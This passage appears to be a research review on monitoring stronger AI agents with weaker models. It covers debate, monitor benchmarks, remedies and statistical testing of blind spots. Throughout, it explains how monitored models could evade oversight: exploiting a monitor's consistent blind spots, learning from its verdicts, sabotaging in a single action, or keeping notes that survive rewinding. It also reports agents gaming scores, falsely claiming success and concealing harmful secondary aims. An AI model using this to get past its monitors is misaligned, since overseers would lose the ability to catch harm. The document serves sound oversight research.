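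Both theorems support the claim that no outside filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model and every possible kind of harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites them for the broader claim that monitoring can't reliably detect harm. They don't support that, because a monitor could still be reliable for a particular model and a particular list of harms.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

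Suppose a strong model claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. A weak checker can ask the model for two factors, 83 and 97, and multiply them to confirm the claim without searching for factors itself. For numbers with hundreds of digits, multiplying two factors is still quick, while finding them may be impractical.

This check is complete, meaning an honest model can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no model can get a false one accepted, however capable or dishonest it is. Prover-verifier games only approximate these two properties.

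A sound check never accepts a false claim, so a wider capability gap doesn't weaken it. Many proof systems allow a small chance of error, which repetition can reduce. If a cheating model passes a check at most a third of the time, its chance of passing ten in a row is at most 1 in 59,049, provided the checker chooses new random questions each time. Repetition works here because the errors depend on random choices that the model can't foresee, but it wouldn't help a monitor catch what it consistently misses.

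A monitor often has to check claims that usually have no short proof, such as an agent's claim that nothing is wrong with its work. For example, someone can prove that a program contains a back door by pointing to the relevant lines, but there is usually no short way to prove that it contains none. A monitor could instead get help from a second strong model that looks for flaws.

### How debate could help a weak judge

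*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed debate as a way to train strong models. Two debaters take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge rewards whichever said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Counting primes shows how this could work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. The judge asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which must add up to her total. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of a million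 tests. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

Irving and colleagues describe the general case using a judge H that quickly answers yes or no to a question q. In the table, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

| Who helps the judge | The answer is yes if | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P: questions it can answer alone |
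| One model | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: questions where a "yes" has evidence it can check |
| Two models, one statement each | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Questions where a "yes" has evidence that survives every reply |
| Two models, many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: questions a computer could answer with limited memory but almost unlimited time |

The result assumes that both models argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes about the simple question at the end. These are strong assumptions, and tests with real models as judges have had mixed results.

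The paper's small experiment shows what can happen when the judge does make mistakes. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which the two debaters took turns to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, so the liar had in effect found the judge's blind spot. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules created it, because debaters could reveal only the digit's own pixels. An honest debater who could also reveal blank pixels could disprove an 8 by showing a gap where the 8 would have a line.

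### Debaters with limited computing power

In practice, an honest model has limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest model can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. For a legal contract, a person might read a few sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. However, the model must be able to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, even though the person will check very few of them.

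The judge may also need to read only a little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits the judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million, for example, is about 20.

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, so researchers would prefer debates that break a question into parts and examine only the disputed ones, as in the prime-counting example. But a dishonest model can choose parts that are harder than the original question. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime because it has no factor in any of a series of ranges. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. He knows Alice's argument is wrong, but he can't find the range that contains a factor, so he loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem,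 and it also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes having Bob estimate probabilities instead of pointing to the flaw. If exactly one of four subclaims is false and neither model knows which, Bob can call the whole argument false while giving each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. To win, Alice must choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She can't do this better than chance, so obfuscation doesn't help her much.

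But Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by expressing doubt about many of their parts. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most of the sound studies will still support it even if a sixth of all the studies prove worthless. The protection against dishonest arguments doesn't need stability, so when this kind of debate errs, it tends to reject good work rather than accept bad work. The guarantee comes from the paper's July 2026 revision, which corrected a definition of stability that had made the original main theorem wrong.

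### What if neither model is honest?

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. The objection is serious because developers need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any of their strong models.

With only one model, no efficient check works for every task that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every one of a million judgements being right, the checker has to look at them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study robust tasks, in which the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. If a robust result is wrong, more than that fraction of the judgements behind it must be wrong, and random checks will probably find one. If at least 1% are wrong, 300 random checks miss them all only about 5% of the time, whether there are ten thousand judgements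 or ten million.

Many of the harms that monitors look for can be caused by a single action. One command can leak a password, and checking 300 of an agent's 10,000 actions at random would find that command only 3% of the time. Random checks are better suited to work that contains many errors than to a single deliberate act of sabotage.

A developer also has an advantage over the checker in a traditional proof, because it controls the computer that runs the model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the checker return the model to a saved state and ask it a different question. The model can't adjust its answer to fit the other questions, because it has no memory of them. In a test on robust calculations that made up to 67 million calls to an image classifier, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls. The guarantee fails if the model can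 keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset, which many agents could do.

Judges can also fail in ways the mathematics leaves out. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people assessed answers from a GPT-4 model that they knew was usually right. They tested two simple aids, arguments for both answers and research guidance from the model, and neither gave an overall advantage. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Honest debaters may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that models can pursue hidden aims through truthful statements, for instance by disclosing information that should stay private.

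### Which result applies to a monitor?

A weak monitor can make up for limited computing power by questioning stronger models. The filtering theorem relies on a calculation too long for a fast filter to perform, but debate can settle disputes over such calculations. If two strong models disagree about the result of a million steps, they can keep halving the disputed stretch until, after about 20 rounds, a weak monitor acting as judge has only one step to check. The monitor could therefore decide a question it couldn't decide alone, as long as one of the strong models was honest.

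| What the monitor sees | Computing time | Can it ask questions? | What the theory establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | Much less than the model's | No | For some models, it has blind spots it can't close |
| The prompt and output | Possibly more than the model's | No | The same, if harm is extremely hard to recognise |
| A claim and checkable evidence | Little | Not needed | It need not accept any false claims |
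| A debate | Little | The models question each other | It can settle very hard questions if one model is honest and the judge is reliable |
| Randomly chosen parts of the work | Little | Yes, with rewinding | The risk of error is small if the task is robust |

A typical monitor for a coding agent doesn't fit any of these rows well. It reads the agent's actions as well as the prompt, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't apply, and many of the harms it looks for are easier to recognise than those in the theorem about outputs. But it usually gives a score without asking questions or receiving evidence that it can fully check, so the guarantees don't apply either. Complexity theory therefore leaves open whether such a monitor has blind spots that a stronger model could exploit. A developer has to test for these blind spots, or change the set-up so that the agent must supply evidence the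 monitor can check.

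## How well do weaker monitors perform, and what improves them?

In tests of real monitors, cheap models miss a good deal of misbehaviour even when nobody is trying to evade them. Developers can improve monitoring, for instance by giving the monitor better information or adding a second one. But most of these gains were measured on fixed sets of examples, and a monitored model with information about an improvement might change its behaviour in response.

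### Misses on a standard test

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors, most of them cheap to run. They collected 1,505 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair that misbehaved and one that did not. The misbehaviour was of three kinds:

- Safety violations, such as writing insecure code or helping with a harmful request.
- Sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a user who claims to be certain of a different one.
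- Gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in how people or programs will assess its work.

The table gives results for four of the monitors when they answered only yes or no.

| Monitor | Missed safety violations | Missed sycophancy | Missed gaming | Missed overall | False alarms overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 36% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 17% | 41% |
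| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 30% | 39% |

All four monitors flagged about a third or more of the harmless answers, which is far too many for real use. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because many of the test requests were meant to provoke misbehaviour. Some labels may also be wrong. For harmful requests, Yang and colleagues treated whichever of two answers people preferred as harmless, but the preferred answer can still do harm. Newer models now outperform all four, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact rates.

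The monitors had different weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 missed almost no safety violations but a third of the sycophantic answers, while GPT-4o mini did worst on safety violations. DeepSeek-V3 caught so many violations partly because it flagged answers readily, including 47% of the harmless answers in the safety category. Stronger models are poor at predicting an individual weak model's errors from general knowledge, but they could learn from a published table like this one which kinds of misbehaviour a particular monitor tends to miss.

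Across the 22 monitors, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Changing the instructions usually reduced one type of error but increased the other. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its misses fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarms rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3 14B was an exception. The same request lowered its misses from 30% to 20% and its false alarms from 39% to 36%.

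### Cheating or honest failure?

An agent's score can overstate its progress because the agent cheated or made mistakes. Mistakes are much more common, so a monitor that treats every inflated score as cheating will raise many false alarms. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can tell the difference. A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, matched orders to delivery records and could see a score based on how many orders it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by dropping required orders from its list or marking orders complete without evidence. A program labeled each of the 60 runs by replaying it. The agent had tried to cheat in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35.

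Each monitor's instructions either named the two forbidden actions or defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress. AUROC here measures only how well the monitors distinguished cheating from honest failures with inflated scores.

| Monitor | Definition of cheating | Cheating caught, of 14 | False alarms on honest failures, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Named actions | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
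| Llama 8B | Named actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Effect on score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Named actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | Named actions | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Rewording the instructions made the 8B monitor miss too much instead of flagging too much. Gemini separated the cases better under both sets of instructions. The AUROC of 0.80 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.93, because there were only 14 cases of cheating. Gemini was also much better at the task than the agent, completing nine of ten clean runs while the agent completed two. The result therefore supports using a more capable monitor, but provides little evidence about weak monitors watching strong agents.

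The two fixed rules beat every model at catching the kinds of cheating they described. They caught none of a third kind, in which an agent raised its score by completing extra orders that nobody asked for. Gemini also flagged none of 25 scripted runs of this kind, under either set of instructions. It mentioned the extra orders in 82 of its 100 explanations but treated the runs as incomplete work. The 8B monitor flagged all 25, and with the ordinary record it flagged none of 25 similar honest failures, but all of its explanations described things that had not happened.

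Gemini's failure is a dangerous blind spot because it was so consistent that anyone who saw a few of its verdicts could predict the rest. As in many of the failures that Ben-Levi and colleagues categorized, the monitor detected the problem but misjudged it. Kezendirane cites related work by Advani (2026) on agents that falsely claim success. In that work, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another, and simple text classifiers did better.

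### What the monitor needs to see

A monitor can also miss an error because it lacks the facts to recognise it, and using a more capable model won't necessarily solve that. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges assess answers with and without the material that the answers had to respect. In one example, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

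On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Adding the source changed the result by about 0.2, while switching between judges changed it by only about 0.02, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

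With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its recall, which is the share of errors it found. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. On news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the source removed 82% of the gain in precision from the source. Kumar and colleagues, who work for an AI company, wrote down their predictions before running the tests. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set, so their measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them.

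Extra detail hurt monitors in Kezendirane's tests too. When the monitors received a summary of how each action had changed the order list, the 8B monitor's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 under the named-actions instructions. Gemini caught fewer cases of cheating with the summary. Kezendirane also cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

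Anthropic removes explanations written by the monitored model partly because they might persuade the monitor to approve a dangerous action, but such explanations can also make a monitor too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that checked restaurant recommendations, half of which contained an error. The models caught at least 99% of errors no matter how much detail the assistant gave about how it had verified its choice. However, more detail led some models to flag more correct recommendations as wrong. In the model most affected, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude Opus models barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate the problem.

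The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues always showed the models a review that contradicted the wrong recommendation, which left little room for persuasion. Anthropic's monitor has to decide whether a user's instruction covered an action, which is often debatable. In both cases, a developer has reason to leave out claims the monitor can't check.

### Training on known misbehaviour

Training can teach a monitor to recognise the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on examples of insecure and secure code. In detecting insecure code, its miss rate fell from 15% to 0.3% and its false-alarm rate from 40% to 3%. But its miss rate rose from 43% to 90% on programming answers that gamed the assessment, which were not in its training data.

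Before training, the monitor flagged 57% of the gaming answers on those tasks and 47% of the honest ones, which is only slightly better than chance. Afterwards it flagged 10% and 1%, so it had mostly stopped flagging answers on those tasks. Its few remaining flags were more trustworthy, and if it had given a numerical score, a lower threshold might have recovered some of the misses. As a yes-or-no monitor, though, it now had a larger blind spot than the one training had removed. A monitor trained on the full collection of examples still missed 78% of the gaming in code.

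The test answers were fixed, so the study does not measure how a monitored model would respond to a retrained monitor. A model that knew what the monitor was trained on would have a good idea of what it might still miss.

### Giving the monitor hints

Ben-Levi and colleagues left their monitors untrained and gave them extra facts about each action. Their monitors work in two stages. In the first, a model reads the whole record and picks out at least ten steps that matter most. In the second, a model reads only those steps and gives a suspicion score. Three tools supply hints to both stages:

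- One links steps that touch the same file or other resource, so that the monitor can follow harm spread over several steps.
- Another runs standard security scanners over each step.
- The third compares what each step did with a list of what the user's request allowed. A separate model writes this list from the request alone.

The researchers tested six weak monitors on 1,037 harmful records from Claude Opus 4.6 and 620 harmless ones. Hints raised AUROC for all six, by as much as 0.21 for the two weakest. At a 5% false alarm rate, five of the six caught a larger share of the harmful records, by up to 19 percentage points. With hints, the monitors read only 16% to 19% more text, and writing the list of permitted actions took one short call to a cheap model.

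Even so, the best monitor caught only 51.8% of the harmful records. Hints corrected about a quarter (305) of the 1,200 failures that the researchers had sorted. With hints, the monitors now rarely overlooked the harmful action, but they still often accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tried several further changes on 400 of the records. These results are less precise because only 200 of those records were harmless, so a 5% limit on false alarms allowed at most ten.

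| Change | Monitor | Harmful records caught |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging five scores from the second stage | Qwen3.6 Flash | 51% → 60% |
| Averaging five scores from the second stage | GPT-5.4 mini | 43% → 49% |
| Adding a sceptical note on how the agent might be deceiving the monitor | GPT-5.4 mini | 43% → 60% |
| Adding the same kind of note | GPT-4.1 mini | 18% → 14% |
| Using Qwen3.6 Flash for the second stage only | GPT-4.1 mini | 18% → 46% |

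Averaging helps only with random misses. The last row may be the most useful to a developer on a budget. Using Qwen for both stages caught 51%, so most of the benefit came from using a better model in the second stage, which reads much less text.

The harmful records came from an existing collection, and the agent that produced them was not responding to the hints. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent familiar with the rules might avoid triggering them. They suggest running the monitor both with and without hints, so that the hints can't distract it from harm it would otherwise catch. In the worst case, they expect this to perform about as well as the original monitor.

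### Adding a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 together found 43% of the errors, while one fresh Opus 4.6 session and GPT-5.4 together found 57%.

Some of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair's 57%. A cheaper second reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a fresh session of the original model. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of mixing models, because a program matched the reviews to error descriptions in Korean, but many of the same-model reviews were in English.

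The mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Their separate results imply that they would have missed about 54 if their misses were independent. A second model helps only with the blind spots it doesn't share with the first, and this experiment suggests that the two share more than chance would produce. The second model also adds its own false alarms. About 70% of each reviewer's findings matched no planted error, although some of them may have been real faults.

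The errors in Song's study were planted in advance, so no model was choosing them to get past both reviewers. A model that did so would have fewer errors to choose from, because both reviewers would have to miss them, but those errors may be easier to predict. Stronger models in the prediction studies were better at anticipating mistakes that weak models share than mistakes peculiar to one of them. A second monitor may therefore help less against deliberate errors than against unintentional ones. This is an inference, and a developer could test it by asking a strong model to predict which errors one monitor would miss, and then which errors two monitors would both miss.

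### Questioning the monitored model

A monitor can also ask the agent about what it is doing. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as handling email, together with a harmful secondary aim. The monitor could ask about actions it had seen but could not block anything. Agents that expected questions but received none achieved the harmful aim in 46.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% when a monitor asked them questions. The study used only ten main tasks, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 9 to 43 percentage points.

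Questioning also reduced harm in all six pairings where the monitor was weaker than the agent, as measured by an index of general capability. When GPT-4.1 mini questioned three stronger agents, harm fell by an average of 16.7 points. Stock questions that didn't refer to the agent's actions left harm almost unchanged, at 44.4%.

Frequent questioning also lowered the share of harmless tasks that agents completed, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points depending on the monitor. The main monitor, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged about ten questions per harmless run. When it asked only about behaviour that seemed unclear or concerning, agents achieved the harmful aim in 29.3% of runs, and the estimated drop in harmless tasks completed was at most about 3 points.

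Questioning works by changing what the agent does next. It doesn't remove a monitor's blind spot, because a monitor can ask only about behaviour it notices. The questions also come after the action that prompted them, so they can't prevent harm done by a single action. Seeing the monitor's first question did help later judges identify runs with a harmful aim, but seeing the agent's answer gave no consistent benefit.

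Of these remedies, this one came closest to being tested against an adapting model. The harm still fell by 18 to 26 percentage points when the researchers told agents to persist with the harmful aim, told them to conceal it, or told them they could deceive the monitor. However, these agents were following written instructions, and none had trained against the monitor. Shan and colleagues warn that questions show an agent which behaviour attracts attention. Over many runs, an agent could learn from them much as it could from the monitor's verdicts.

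### Sending flagged cases to people

Human reviewers can correct a monitor's false alarms but not its misses, because they see only the runs it flags. Suppose ten of 10,000 agent runs are harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitor in Ben-Levi's study would flag about five of them, along with about 500 harmless runs, so even perfect reviewers would find only those five. With more reviewers, the developer could lower the threshold for flagging runs and catch more harmful ones, but this does little for harmful runs that the monitor gives the same low scores as harmless ones.

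Reviewers could find such runs by also reading a random sample of what the monitor passed. If they read 1% of unflagged runs, they would have a 1% chance of reading any particular run that the monitor missed. If an agent had used the same blind spot in 300 runs, they would have about a 95% chance of reading at least one. The developer could then correct the monitor if the reviewers recognised the harm, but it is optimistic to assume they would. In Anthropic's test, people usually approved a plainly dangerous command, and the errors that survived Kirchner's training game were harder for people to spot as well.

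A monitor's explanation can also mislead the person who reads it. The 8B monitor in Kezendirane's study correctly flagged all 25 runs with the unfamiliar form of cheating, but its stated reasons were false, so a reviewer who checked them might have dismissed the alerts.

Human review also takes time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an incident in which its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Rein writes that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. None of the studies above tested human review against a model that was adapting to it.

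### When the monitored model tries to evade

Monitors look less reliable in deliberate tests than in ordinary ones. Kezendirane cites Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors became less reliable when agents knew about them, although weaker models could monitor stronger ones with a suitable setup. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its own agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

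OpenAI made changes after the review, which Rein carried out for the evaluation group METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that the company says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this. OpenAI also wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This second change matters because even a capable monitor can't flag activity it never reads, and a miss rate doesn't measure how much activity goes unread.

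UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. The 25 experts interviewed for it disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, with safeguards such as blocking, will be enough to prevent harm.

### Choosing a monitor

The strongest evidence is about what a monitor should see. It needs the user's instructions and the material that would reveal a mistake, preferably with the relevant parts selected and labelled. Kumar's and Chen's experiments support this directly, although both concerned written answers and recommendations. Anthropic's tests provide some support for removing the agent's own explanations from what the monitor sees. Removing them may also protect the monitor from a model skilled at deception, but this is an inference.

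Monitors are often more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. Yang and colleagues found that the version of Qwen3 4B that reasons first missed much less than the version that answers directly, but two DeepSeek models, one of which reasons, had similar miss rates. In Kenton's experiments, a policy exploited a judge faster when the judge could not reason. The claim that reasoning also makes a monitor harder to predict is inferred from maths questions, where the predicting model had to answer without reasoning.

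Direct evidence shows that a monitor that differs from the monitored model catches some errors that a copy of that model would miss, though a model's family is a poor guide to how different its errors are. Evidence from jailbreaks and prediction tests also suggests that using a copy or close relative of the monitored model is risky. It is still only an inference that a monitor with unusual errors is safer against a model that is looking for those errors, because such a monitor still has blind spots.

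Keeping past verdicts secret has the least direct support. Models learn to exploit judges that reward them, and forecasters trained on a model's past behaviour predict it better than outsiders can, but none of these studies measured how much a monitored model gains from seeing a monitor's verdicts. This indirect evidence is still strong enough to act on. A developer could keep verdicts out of the agent's context and later models' training data, and avoid using the same model as both training judge and monitor.

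Secrecy also deprives an honest agent of useful feedback, though feedback from a poorly informed monitor may not help. In one of Kumar's tests, a system revised its answers using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told it to revise without giving it any reports, the share rose to 87%.

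## What does it show if a search finds no blind spot?

When a test of a monitor finds no misses, what this shows about how much harm could still get through depends on how the tester chose the inputs. A random sample puts an upper limit on the monitor's average miss rate. A deliberate search that finds nothing shows only that one searcher, with the knowledge and budget it had, failed to find a miss.

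### What random testing can establish

Suppose a monitor flags all 300 harmful inputs in a test, and the tester drew them independently from one source. If the monitor's true miss rate on that source is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 cases in a test, and one with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. If a monitor catches all 300, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of cases tested, so 3,000 cases without a miss put the miss rate below 0.1%.

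The usual error bars don't work when a search finds no failures. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out, the standard formula then gives an uncertainty of zero. A monitor that caught 20 harmful inputs out of 20 would appear to have a miss rate of exactly 0%, when the true rate could easily be 10%.

The table shows how often a monitor with a given miss rate would pass a test without a single miss.

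| True miss rate | 300 cases | 3,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues from similar calculations that clean results deserve more credit than critics of safety tests give them, provided the failure would be fairly common. A run of 520 cases with no failures cuts the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but cuts the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

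These figures assume independent cases, but testers often write a few scenarios and vary the details. If 300 cases consist of 30 scenarios with ten variants each, and verdicts within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the test is equivalent to about 158 independent cases. The correction is the same as for a panel of correlated judges, dividing 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.1. The limit then rises from 1% to 1.9%. If all ten variants of a scenario always get the same verdict, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10%.

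A search can also find no blind spot because the test failed to record the monitor's misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before trusting a report of none. In a monitor test, a person or a model has to decide which inputs are harmful. If a model decides, and it has the same blind spot as the monitor, it will label the missed inputs harmless and the test will record no misses. Testers can avoid this by planting the harm themselves, so that they know which inputs contain it.

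### Random tests and models that search

A random test limits the monitor's average miss rate only for inputs drawn the same way as the test cases, but a monitored model can choose its inputs. Suppose a monitor misses every harmful command written in one rare format, which accounts for one in 10,000 harmful inputs. A test of 300 random harmful inputs would include no examples of the format 97% of the time. A model that knew about the format could get past the monitor every time. A larger test would lower the limit on the average miss rate, but it would reveal this blind spot only if it happened to include the format.

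A model that didn't know about the format could still find it by chance, because 10,000 independent tries would include at least one miss about 63% of the time. Training against a judge can involve that many tries, so a 300-case test is especially weak evidence about a monitor that was also used as a training judge.

An agent doing ordinary work may have only a few tries and no feedback. If it picked one harmful input at random, it would get past this monitor once in 10,000 times. If it kept trying, the monitor would almost certainly flag it long before it succeeded. A search with 10,000 queries and a verdict on each can therefore find a blind spot that the agent could not, and so overstate the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about searches for failures in general, which can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in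 practice and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. But rarity protects a monitor only while the monitored model has no information about the blind spot.

It is therefore worth running both a generous search and a realistic one, because their results mean different things.

| | Finds a miss | Finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Generous search (many tries, verdicts visible) | The blind spot exists, but the monitored model may be unable to find it | Good evidence that the monitored model would fail too, if the searcher was at least as able |
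| Realistic search (few tries, no verdicts) | The monitored model could probably do the same | Weak evidence, because a luckier or better-informed model might succeed |

A tester can also report how success grows with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated this growth for jailbreaks. Its method predicted the success rate over 1,000 tries from 100 samples, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Some models that looked robust on a single try were much less robust over repeated tries.

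### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare for a random test of any practical size to find reliably. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations. A random test of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates from smaller samples.

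Jones and colleagues use near misses. A query that produces no harmful answer on one try may still produce one occasionally, so they measure each query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would show the behaviour if it answered that query repeatedly. Across many queries, the highest of these probabilities tend to follow a regular pattern, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of queries. They give each query the score

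ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is its elicitation probability. They then fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.

The same method could be applied to a monitor by measuring how often it misses each harmful input over repeated runs. Suppose one input in 100 has a miss probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides the logarithm of the miss probability by the same amount. Here the base-10 logarithm goes from −3 to −2, so the next value is −1.33. The forecast is that one input in 10,000 has a miss probability of at least 4.6%. (These numbers are invented.)

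When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, they assumed that the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. That assumption fails when an opponent searches for kinds of input that the test did not contain.

The forecast can fail even without an opponent. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They show that it is too low whenever the riskiest kind of input is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear later. They fix this by training the model until its worst failures fall on the forecast line. In an experiment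 where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer might be able to train a monitor this way, but would still need examples of the rare inputs.

Another method, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then adjusts the count to correct for this. If an altered source produces a particular failure 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered chat models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a query. In one case, rephrasing a query in an ordinary way raised the estimated chance of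 a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A low estimate for one wording could therefore be irrelevant if an opponent can choose another.

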